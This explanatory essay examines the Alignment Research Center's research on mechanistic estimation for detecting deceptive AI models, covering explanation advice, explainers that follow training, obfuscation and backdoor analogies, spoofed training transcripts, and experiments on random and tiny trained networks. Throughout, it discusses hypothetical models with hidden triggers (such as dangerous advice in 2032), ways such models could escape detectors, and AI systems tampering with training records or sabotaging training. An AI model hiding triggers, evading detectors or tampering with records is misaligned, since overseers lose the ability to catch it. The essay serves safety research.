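The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview accepts sampling as a way to learn about the model's input data, but not about the model itself, because training has optimised the weights to look good and "quite possibly to fool us". The same caution should apply to advice that the model writes.

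The verifier V in the circuit conjecture offers some protection, because for 99% of random circuits no string makes it accept, whoever wrote the string. But that protection is of little use if the supplier also designed the circuit. For example, V has to accept circuits that leave n bits untouched, even though many of them lack property P. A deceptive model is not a random circuit either, and V could accept a true explanation of the model's good behaviour in tests.

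One of ARC's ideas would let G partly check the advice. π would be a compressed version of θ, a shorter program that quickly rebuilds it. G could run π and check that it outputs exactly θ. ARC hopes to find an estimator that works without advice on anything that can't be compressed further, and G would apply that estimator to π.

However, G can't easily confirm that π has been compressed as far as possible. A supplier could compress most of the network and leave the part with the trigger unchanged. If that part looked like random numbers, as the output of a good cipher does, G would have no practical way to detect that a shorter description existed. The unlucky function is also a problem, because its only short description is "the unluckiest of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰", and unpacking that means repeating the whole search.

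Without a check, developers also can't use Levin's universal search, which needs a check to determine when to stop. ARC has considered an estimator for random programs that receives no advice and has to look for structure itself. Its accuracy is also averaged over programs, and one particular 1,000-bit program has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in that average. The accuracy condition would allow G to be completely wrong about that program until G had time for about 10³⁰⁰ runs.

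### Attacks that are fast only because someone else did the work

Cryptographers have argued over a similar omission in their definitions. They commonly call a system 2¹²⁸-secure if no attack that runs in at most 2¹²⁸ steps has a high chance of success. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, point out that this counts the steps needed to run an attack but not those needed to find it. They give overwhelming evidence that several widely used systems are not 2¹²⁸-secure by this definition, although the people using those systems are in no danger.

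One of these systems is P-256, an elliptic curve used for digital signatures. The curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and breaking a key means working out the secret number of times someone added a known point to itself to reach the public key. The best ordinary attack takes about 2¹²⁸ additions. The attack with advice uses walks, in which a fixed rule determines the next point from the current one, so two walks that meet stay together. To prepare the advice, someone takes about 2⁸⁵ walks of about 2⁸⁵ steps each and records where they end. These walks cover about 2¹⁷⁰ points in total. The attacker then starts a new walk from the public key. Each step has about a 2⁻⁸⁶ chance of landing on a covered point, so a walk of similar length has a good chance of joining an old one. The new walk then leads to a recorded endpoint, which reveals the secret number.

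Given the table, the attack takes only about 2⁸⁶ additions. Making the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ additions, four trillion times as many as the ordinary attack.

For the cipher AES, the helpful string can be much shorter. By a counting argument, there is almost certainly a 192-bit string that turns a simple hash of the cipher's output into a test that distinguishes AES from a random permutation with an advantage of about 2⁻⁶¹. This advantage is tiny, but far larger than the definition was supposed to allow. The best known method for finding the string would try about 2¹⁸⁹ candidates and compute 2¹²⁸ hashes for each.

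Some cryptographers have good reasons to include precomputation. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* notes that real systems have fixed parameters, so a dedicated attacker may do work in advance to speed up later attacks. It models the result of this work as a limited number of bits of advice. The work can also be spread over many targets, since the same table works against every P-256 key. But Bernstein and Lange argue that even with 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) targets, making the table would take 2¹³⁰ operations per key, more than attacking each key directly.

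They also reject the argument that overestimating attackers is safer. A user with a limited budget might weaken a part of the system that real attackers can reach in order to strengthen a part that only an impossible precomputation threatens.

Ignoring the work of finding the advice is a worse omission in deception detection than in cryptography. In cryptography, it makes a codebreaker look stronger than any real one, which tends to make people cautious. In deception detection, the defenders receive the advice, so the omission makes the detector look stronger than it is. Developers also cannot spread the work over many models, because each model needs its own π.

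One of Bernstein and Lange's remedies would carry over well. They suggest counting only attacks that a small program can print with limited computation. The size limit prevents the program from simply storing the attack. The corresponding claim for explanations would be that a program of, say, at most a megabyte can read θ and print a good π within a stated amount of computation. If π were a trillion parameters long and couldn't be compressed much, this would be a meaningful claim even about a single model, because a megabyte couldn't hold it. But it would be a claim about finding π, which the appeal to advice was meant to avoid.

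If developers use G with some string π and a deceptive model still goes undetected, this does not refute the matching sampling principle. They may have had the wrong string, and they can't tell unless checking it is feasible. The principle would guarantee only that someone who already has the right string could detect the deception.

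## Can the explanation be built while the model is trained?

The most natural source of advice is the training run. Developers can keep the training transcript, including the random seed, the order of the data and every change to the weights. The explainer, E, would follow the run and write the explanation π as the model is trained.

The Alignment Research Center calls this the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle. The requirements on the estimator G are otherwise the same as before, but π now has a source. The conjecture is that every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into weights T(s), has an explainer E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), with

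- Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).
- 𝔼_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Here 𝔼 is an average, to distinguish it from the explainer. The accuracy condition now averages over seeds s as well as contexts c.

The seed fixes the starting weights and the choice of data at each step, so E can repeat the whole run. ARC expects memory to follow the same pattern as time, so a training algorithm with limited memory would have an explainer with the same limit. If neither T nor E has any limits, the conjecture reduces to the one about advice, because T can then search for the worst weights and E for the most helpful string.

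### One step of training

In a typical step of gradient descent, T uses the seed to pick a batch of examples, measures the model's loss on them and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. E starts the step with an explanation of the old weights. It can use everything T computed, and it must produce an explanation of the new weights by the end of the step.

Suppose the model already has a unit that tracks the year a document was written, because this helps it predict dates. The current π describes how the unit works and states that the model's engineering advice does not depend on it. Then a training step on a batch in which good advice varies with the year raises the weight between the unit and the advice from 0 to 0.02, which makes that statement false. E has a record of which weight changed, by how much and in response to which examples, so it can replace the statement with a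 short description of the new connection. If later steps strengthen the connection until the model gives dangerous advice in 2032, π will already include the dependence on the year. Somebody with only the finished model would have to find that connection among perhaps a trillion others.

In real networks, units don't come with labels, and a single training step changes nearly every weight, often because of chance features of the batch. E has to separate these chance changes from the ones that add structure. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, suggest treating the weights of a partly trained network as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They leave the details to future work.

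### What finished weights can hide

The main argument for following the training run comes from cryptography. Obfuscation means scrambling a program, and the relevant form is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which scrambled version came from which program.

Most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program. For that reason, Michael Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, considers analyzing finished weights hopeless in the worst case.

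ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a related proof. An attacker has an ordinary function and an altered copy that behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger. A defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no defender limited to polynomial time can do noticeably better than guessing. But a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two cases apart. ARC hopes that information about the training run can similarly help a defender detect deceptive models.

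ARC acknowledges that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction. Looser scrambling is more plausible, since researchers already find trained networks largely unreadable.

Winer proposes noting each piece of structure as training adds it. Whenever the model learns a fact, E adds the fact to π. In one of the overview's examples, a model learns something no human knows, that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the model's plan relied on these chemicals, G could use the same fact to include the damage in its estimate. Extracting every such fact from the finished model looks infeasible for cryptographic reasons, but Winer thinks the training process probably gives access to them all.

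The cryptography is good evidence that finished weights are not enough in the worst case, but it doesn't show that a transcript of training would be enough. The finished weights already determine what the model will do on any input, but that information is hard to extract. A transcript contains more information, but it is also vastly longer, and E can spend at most a constant multiple of the training time analyzing it.

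### A short program and a seed

The overview from the Alignment Research Center explores what π might look like using AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, with no training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is enough to determine the entire network.

This description is complete, but G could hardly use it, because finding out anything about the network would mean running the program and so repeating the training. The finished weights are quick to run, but they are long and their structure is hard to see. Winer tentatively suggests that π could be a series of programs between these extremes, each longer and faster to run than the last. A program in the middle might contain some principles of good play that the network learned early, which would let the program skip the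 games that led to them.

The idea draws on a measure called sophistication, which ignores random detail in a string. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string would be a typical member. A string of random digits, for example, has no description shorter than itself, but knowing that it is random is enough to know everything important about it. AlphaZero is extremely unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be quite typical of the networks that its training program produces with different seeds. If π described that narrower set, an estimator that worked only for typical members might be good enough.

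It is unclear whether E could find these programs in time. In the Alignment Research Center's discussion of π as a compressed version of the weights, Neyman doesn't know whether an explaining process has enough time to find the matching compression whenever a training process has enough time to find a network with special structure. Neyman considers the question promising enough to explore.

AlphaZero is also an easy case, because everything in the network comes from the program or the seed. A language model learns from a huge body of text that no short program could regenerate, and some of that text may contain things nobody can explain.

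### Where the scrambling happens

Consider a training program that builds a component B out of 1,000 logic gates. B checks the year and changes the model's behaviour if it is 2032. The program then uses random bits from the seed to scramble B into B′, which has a million gates and no visible structure, and puts B′ into the model.

Someone with only the finished model may have no feasible way to recover B, but E has the seed, so it can rerun the program until just before the scrambling, copy B into π, and add that B′ computes the same function. This takes no longer than the original training, and G can then analyse a thousand gates instead of a million.

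Suppose instead that B′ is already in the training data or in an older network that the developers start from. Somebody else did the scrambling, with random bits that are not in the seed. The transcript now shows a million gates entering the model but not where they came from. Even with a perfect record of this run, E is in the same position as somebody who has only the finished weights.

This doesn't refute the conjecture. The ready-made B′ is the same for every seed, so formally it is part of the training algorithm T. The conjecture requires only that some E exists for this T, and E can be a program with B stored inside it. Whoever made B′ could write that program, but the developers couldn't. Similarly, the collision-finders in Rogaway's puzzle exist, but nobody knows how to write them.

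Somebody could even scramble the training program so that it went from the seed to B′ without B ever appearing in memory. Developers would then learn nothing by following the program step by step. A suitable E would still exist, since it could run the unscrambled program, but the developers would probably have no feasible way to derive it from the scrambled one. This is a reason to doubt that any universal explainer could explain the results of an arbitrary T, though gradient descent, at least, is an openly documented algorithm.

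A more serious worry is that gradient descent has no separate scrambling stage. E succeeded in the favourable case because B existed in plain form at one moment during the run. Gradient descent might instead strengthen thousands of weak connections at once, none of which means anything alone, until together they check the year. E would then have the full training history, but the mechanism would never have existed in a simple form. On the other hand, gradient descent isn't designed to hide anything, and each of its steps responds to measurable effects on the loss, which E can measure too. Nobody knows whether those measurements are enough for E to build an explanation.

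### What the record has to contain

Real training runs are hard to record completely. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers how an outsider could verify a company's training runs. It defines a training transcript as the settings of the run (including the seed), the sequence of training data, and intermediate information such as snapshots of the weights. It describes the final weights as a *nearly* deterministic result of the settings and data, so a later rerun might not reproduce them exactly. Storing every update for later would take two million terabytes for a million updates to a trillion parameters at two bytes each. E should therefore preferably work while the original run is in progress.

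The record must also be genuine. Developers have little reason to falsify their own records, but many of them build on models from other companies and would have to rely on those companies' records. One catastrophe the Alignment Research Center wants to prevent is an AI system sabotaging a newer model's training, and a system capable of that might also be able to tamper with the record.

Repeating the run would not necessarily expose a false record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes how a trainer may be able to construct a "spoof" transcript, which leads to exactly the same weights but is not how the trainer obtained them. A spoof could, for example, start from supposedly random weights that already contained B′. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers some protection against this. In one of its methods, the trainer commits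 to a random seed beforehand in a way that others can verify, which makes it harder to pass off specially prepared starting weights as random. Another method detects whether a particular example was used in training, relying on the fact that models temporarily overfit to their training data. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from earlier research on proving that somebody had trained a model.

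Checking only part of a run takes less compute but is a much weaker check. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how a trainer can save checkpoints so that a verifier can recompute the steps between any two of them. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, and the trainer inserted B′ during one of them. A verifier who recomputes 50 randomly chosen stretches has a 5% chance of including that one. Recomputing them all means repeating the training, which E's time limit allows but which may take more compute than an outside inspector has.

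The record also has to include pre-training. Companies usually pre-train a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it for particular uses. If E starts at fine-tuning, it begins with an entire network that it can't explain. Without the pre-training transcript, the developers might have to train a new model from scratch. But during pre-training, the behaviour that will matter later doesn't exist yet. E can explain why the model predicts text well at that stage, and that explanation has to be general enough to extend to whatever fine-tuning adds.

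Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, complicates this because E can follow all of the student's training but not how the teacher produced its outputs. The Alignment Research Center is willing to learn about natural input data from samples, apart from the risk that somebody has poisoned the data. A teacher model's outputs don't deserve the same trust, because they come from a model that training has optimised. If they contain a subtle bias, the student can learn it as though it were a fact about the world, and E can't find the reason for the bias in the student's training. E would then need the teacher's transcript, and perhaps those of earlier models that helped to train the teacher. The same problem arises with any AI-written text in the training data.

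### One explainer for each training method

Even with a perfect transcript, someone still has to write E, because "for every T there is an E" is only an existence claim. But finding E would be far more useful than finding a single π, since an explainer for a given training method would work for every run of that method, or about 10⁷⁷ possible runs if seeds are 256 bits long. Researchers could develop E on small networks, perhaps prove something about it, and share it much as they share training algorithms now, so the effort of finding it would be spread over many models.

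The formal conjecture treats the training data as part of the training algorithm T, so a new dataset makes a new T, which could need a completely different explainer E. Developers would want one explainer that accepts any ordinary dataset as input, and assuming that one exists is stronger than assuming the conjecture.

It is also the kind of assumption a reduction would need, provided it names a specific E and the training runs on which E works.

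### An average over seeds

Naming E would not be enough on its own, because the conjecture requires accuracy only on average over seeds, and developers deploy one model.

Suppose the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. One run in a hundred produces an openly bad model that causes a catastrophe on 10% of inputs. One run in a million produces a deceptive model that causes one on 1% of inputs, and E misses the cause entirely, so G returns zero. G is exactly right about every other model. Its average squared error over seeds is then

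10⁻⁶ × 0.01² = 10⁻¹⁰,

while the openly bad models alone contribute 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁴ to the average variance. G therefore meets the accuracy condition until its budget reaches about nine million runs. A few hundred random samples from the deceptive model would probably have revealed a catastrophe. The openly bad models, which any test would catch, make the standard so lenient that G can overlook the dangerous one.

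Developers don't choose seeds at random either. They train a model, test it, and try again if they don't like the result. Suppose 999 runs in 1,000 produce a deceptive model, and the detector misses 1% of these. The developers discard every model it flags. Of the models that pass, about ten in eleven are deceptive, even though the detector is right 99% of the time.

The conjecture covers this situation in a sense. "Train until a model passes the tests" is itself a training algorithm, so it should have its own explainer, which would need a record of the discarded runs as well as the successful one. Wu and colleagues' version of the conjecture allows for this by giving the estimator "the training trajectory or selection process" of the parameters.

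But if the developers then use that explainer to decide which models pass, they change the training algorithm again, and the conjecture would pair the new algorithm with yet another explainer. This problem arises in the Alignment Research Center's plan, where the last stage is to optimise the model against G's estimate. The plan therefore needs an E that stays accurate when E itself is part of the training. The conjecture doesn't guarantee one, because it only guarantees an E for a T that is already fixed.

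### A network with one trained layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made some progress on a very simple trained network. It has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ units, and one output. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the n₁ output weights v. ARC divides the problem into two parts. First, G has to estimate the network's average output on random inputs as accurately as sampling could, for every possible v. Second, E has to read the full training transcript and produce π in time proportional to the transcript's length.

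ARC's method for random networks tracks summary statistics of each layer, such as averages and correlations, and drops the most complicated ones. Dropping them is unsafe here because training could produce a v for which they matter. So ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate everything before the network's final activation function. The polynomial's degree-1 coefficients form a list of n₀ numbers, its degree-2 coefficients an n₀ × n₀ grid, and its degree-3 coefficients a cube. These arrays, called tensors, are the advice.

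The tensors have to fit into a π about as long as v. With 100 inputs and a million hidden units, the tensors up to degree 3 contain about 177,000 distinct numbers, which fit easily. Degree 4 would add 4.4 million more, too many to fit. According to the Alignment Research Center, π has room for every tensor G needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than n₁, which here means a budget of fewer than a million runs.

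ARC believes that E can learn the tensors alongside gradient descent. The mathematics makes this plausible. Let wᵢ be the list of weights into hidden unit i, and suppose for simplicity that every wᵢ has length 1. The tensor of degree d is then a constant times

Σᵢ vᵢ (wᵢ ⊗ wᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ wᵢ),

with d copies of wᵢ in each product. When a training step changes some vᵢ, the tensor changes in direct proportion, so E can keep it up to date.

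The same formula limits what we can learn from this example. Anyone who has the finished weights can calculate the tensors from them without the transcript. With the numbers above, that takes roughly as much arithmetic as 2,000 runs of the network. An estimator limited to the arithmetic of 100 runs can't do that calculation, so the advice is useful, but following the training saves time at most. A better test of Winer's argument would be a network whose structure is easy to record during training and infeasible to recover afterwards.

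Even with the tensors, G has to calculate what they imply about the average output, and this part was unsolved in 2025. The calculation is an infinite sum. Each term multiplies several copies of the tensors, connected in a particular pattern, and the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of copies. Four copies of the degree-3 tensor can be connected in two ways, eight copies in 20 ways and twelve copies in 509. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can add up enough terms by brute force in the time available, but a layer that is only large requires a faster method. ARC was looking for efficient ways to evaluate the patterns, and for ways to abandon a pattern early when an intermediate result shows that it can contribute almost nothing.

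A solution would still cover only a narrow case, because most networks have more layers, all of them trained, and receive inputs that are far from random. Neyman also expected that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would run slower than sampling in practice.

By November 2026, ARC had not published a separate write-up of the two-layer result, although it had launched a contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In May, Wu and colleagues listed trained networks as a key open challenge, one that seemed likely to require access to the training run. They also tried using a mechanistic estimator, without π, to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks and the small network stops being random as soon as it learns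 something.

Winer writes in the Alignment Research Center overview that finding good toy examples in which structure is turned into advice would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

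## How well can explanations be found for actual networks?

Researchers are not yet very good at finding explanations for actual networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC can make good estimates for much larger networks, but only if their weights are random.

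### Estimating a random network without running it

Wu and colleagues studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple standard network design. Every layer has n units, each of which multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds up the results and applies the activation function. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random Gaussian inputs, which is usually done by sampling.

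The alternative is cumulant propagation, which never runs the network on any input. It instead follows the whole distribution of inputs through the layers, using summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the average values of the units. The second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

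1. Start with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations. Their higher cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the weights. Each unit's total is a weighted sum, so its cumulants follow from the previous ones by algebra.
3. Apply the activation function. The method approximates it with polynomials, uses these to calculate the new cumulants, and drops any above a chosen order K.
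4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then return the averages at the output.

With the paper's choice of random weights, the weighted sum of a first-layer unit's inputs is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance of about 2. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zeros, so the unit's average output is 1/√π, or about 0.56. An estimate from a hundred random samples would typically be off by about 0.08, while the formula gives the average directly from the weights.

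After that, the values are no longer Gaussian and the units are correlated. But each unit in the next layer sums many of these values, so its total is close to Gaussian again, and closer in wider networks. In a wide network, raising K by one reduces the mean squared error by roughly a factor of n but makes the basic version of the method take about n times as long.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²), while sampling needs time of order n²/ε². The theorem applies only to networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, and only to fairly precise estimates, where ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the width n grows. At n = 256, the best version is in theory 256 times faster than sampling, before allowing for constants that get worse with depth.

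The main experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't yet cover. The researchers estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers of 256 units, cumulant propagation beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

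Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. In another test, the network's last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was a small probability. The researchers gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every other method tested until they were nearly 10,000 times lower.

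This result is the most encouraging one for anyone worried about rare catastrophes. But it didn't require finding an explanation, because π can be empty for random networks. It is still unknown how hard it is to find a π when there is something to explain.

### A contest on deeper networks

Deep networks are difficult to approximate even when they are random. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Under this conjecture, the bound on the error grows as layers are added unless the network also gets wider.

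In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the estimates. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers of 256 units, and entrants had enough compute to run each one about 65,000 times.

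Sampling did better than ARC might have hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. One reason, according to an entrant's survey of the published methods, *A technique census of Phase 1*, is that the advantage of ARC's own method with K = 3 fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. Small errors in the averages pass from one layer to the next without shrinking, so they build up. Setting K = 4 didn't help, because the calculation ran out of memory.

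The survey misses the methods behind the leading entries, because their creators published nothing about how they worked. These entries had errors roughly 100 times smaller than those of the best published methods. Some of them might have used a new mechanistic method, although the organisers' description of the best entries makes this less likely. The leaders may also be less accurate than their scores indicate, since errors that small are close to the noise in the reference answers.

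For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer experiment. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to one made by propagating averages and covariances and 25% to one made by sampling. Its error was about 25% lower than its baseline's. Mixing the two may be sensible engineering, but it gives up some of the protection against deception, because the sampled part depends on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

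### What training adds

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. For example, if a model changes its behaviour only when eight separate clues about the year all agree, statistics about pairs or triples of those clues may not reveal this. Tracking every cumulant is impractical because a layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million distinct cumulants of third order, 183 million of fourth order and 9.5 billion of fifth order. The Alignment Research Center suspects that π could identify the few that matter. For the network with one trained layer, it has a plausible way to maintain such advice, but the rest of the estimate was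 still unsolved in 2025.

AlgZoo instead starts with trained networks small enough for people to analyze. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. Of these, ARC has mostly studied those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three models that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick out the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden units, which it updates after reading each number, and two outputs, one for each position. Its answer is the position with the higher output.

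ARC found a version with simple weights that does this perfectly. After both numbers have gone in, the first hidden unit contains x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second follows the same rule for x₀ − x₁. For the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units are 2 and 0. The output for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is 2, and the output for the second position is −2. The model therefore picks the first position, where the 3 is.

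The trained model works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. Its two outputs differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the model is always right. In the other two, the model is always right only if the coefficients are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The line where the model changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly from the correct line, x₀ = x₁. The model is wrong only between the two lines, in about 1 part in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000 of the plane. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

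This figure took only a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. But a correct number may not be a full explanation, so ARC also uses a second test called surprise accounting.

Surprise accounting applies the same bookkeeping as the toy circuit that always outputs TRUE. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. If an explanation relies on some fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, that fact adds to the total. So does anything about the model's performance that is still surprising once the explanation is known. For the 10-parameter model, the Alignment Research Center counts:

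| Fact | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 4 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 bits |
| The coefficients nearly match in the other two wedges | about 22 bits |
| The accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 bits |

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so it plausibly used about 40 bits of optimisation. Nobody has measured the exact amount, though, so calling this model "fully understood" is also a judgment.

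In this case, people did find an explanation for a trained network, but they did so by inspecting one finished model and checking its wedges one at a time. They didn't have an algorithm that could do the same for another model.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next model has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC no longer considered it adequate to check every region separately, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one.

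The third model takes ten numbers as input. It has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Each hidden unit can be on or off at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many may never occur. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights contain only about 7,000 bits. An explanation that listed a separate fact for every combination would be far more surprising than the accuracy it was supposed to explain.

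ARC therefore looked for units with a recognisable purpose. One unit approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others track the largest number leaving out the second or third most recent one. These values are useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC built a network by hand on this principle, with 22 hidden units, and it was 99% accurate.

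The trained network has only 16 hidden units, but ARC could describe just five of them this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the units get more complex. ARC had a good explanation of how a network could do the task, but it did not have an adequate estimate of how often this network succeeds.

Sampling can estimate the model's accuracy in a fraction of a second on a laptop. Running the model 10,000 times takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider matching sampling mechanistically on this model a major research breakthrough, and has made it a public challenge. An estimator could pass a test on the original model by simply printing its accuracy, 95.3%, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and judging the estimator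 on many altered copies.

Outside researchers have since worked out more about how the remaining units work together, including how the hidden values spiral over time to encode a position. They learned much of this by watching the units respond to test inputs, whereas a mechanistic estimate requires deriving it from the weights. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models", and AIcrowd calls the problem "remarkably hard".

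This looks like a problem for ARC's plan, because a method that explains large models would probably have to explain small ones too. Language models can easily do the tasks that AlgZoo models do, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than the 432-parameter one that ARC couldn't explain. The result also bears directly on how much computation it takes to find an explanation. ARC wants explaining a model to take about as much computation as training it, which is very little for a model with 432 parameters.

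The failure is limited evidence, for two reasons. ARC analysed the finished weights mostly by hand, so it hasn't tested an explainer that follows the network through training. The network may also be confusing partly because it is small. The hand-built network needed 22 hidden units to keep its calculations separate, while the trained one had only 16. A larger network with spare units might be tidier, but this isn't guaranteed.

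None of this is much evidence that short explanations don't exist. The 432-parameter model may well have one, but it wouldn't help developers who needed it today if nobody had found it.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Developers may not need a complete explanation. In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried the narrower task of estimating how often a small trained language model would produce a particular, very unlikely output.

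Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, runs the model on them, and corrects for having chosen them deliberately. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate how often those values would lead to the rare output. In one comparison, both beat ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling did better.

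This comparison didn't expose a weakness of importance sampling, which is that it works only if the search can get close to inputs that trigger the behaviour. If the trigger is an input whose hash begins with a long run of zeros, no feasible search would find one. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input, but it works only if the rare behaviour extends the normal pattern of the model's internal values, which may not be true of a deceptive model's trigger.

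In the later tests on random networks, cumulant propagation outperformed sampling by a wide margin, reversing the earlier ranking. But those networks were untrained, so the earlier result is still a reason to doubt that looking inside a trained language model automatically gives a better estimate than testing it.

### Handing the search to AI

AI systems might find explanations that people can't. These systems work best on problems with a precise test for success, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" to give them, so it looked for a property that a program could measure.

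The idea was to add up an estimator's expected squared error at budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. Sampling's error after m runs is proportional to 1/m, so its total grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the total finite, which would mean beating sampling by at least a small, logarithmic factor. If so, researchers could have told AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

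The idea worked for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. But the general conjecture is very likely false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which ARC verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample rules out a step on which the main conjecture depended, but a full disproof may require an extra assumption about computational hardness.

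A method could also do well on the test without explaining the model. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them independently at random, also often beat sampling, but they still rely on the model's behaviour on those inputs. An AI system told only to minimise the total error could therefore have returned a better form of testing.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. It slightly lowered Hilton and colleagues' confidence in that principle, and lowered their confidence in finding a simple formal substitute for it by more. The project took about a person-year, and they now consider it a strategic mistake because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the formal problem anyway. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual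 work and infrastructure for using more capable AI.

This seems the right response, because finding explanations takes more than computing power and mathematical skill. An AI system that could settle any precise conjecture would still need somebody to specify what a good explanation of a trained network is.

### Complete or partial explanations

Interpretability researchers disagree about how complete an explanation they should aim for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo after a debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" visions of the field. ARC thinks even the ambitious side has worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones.

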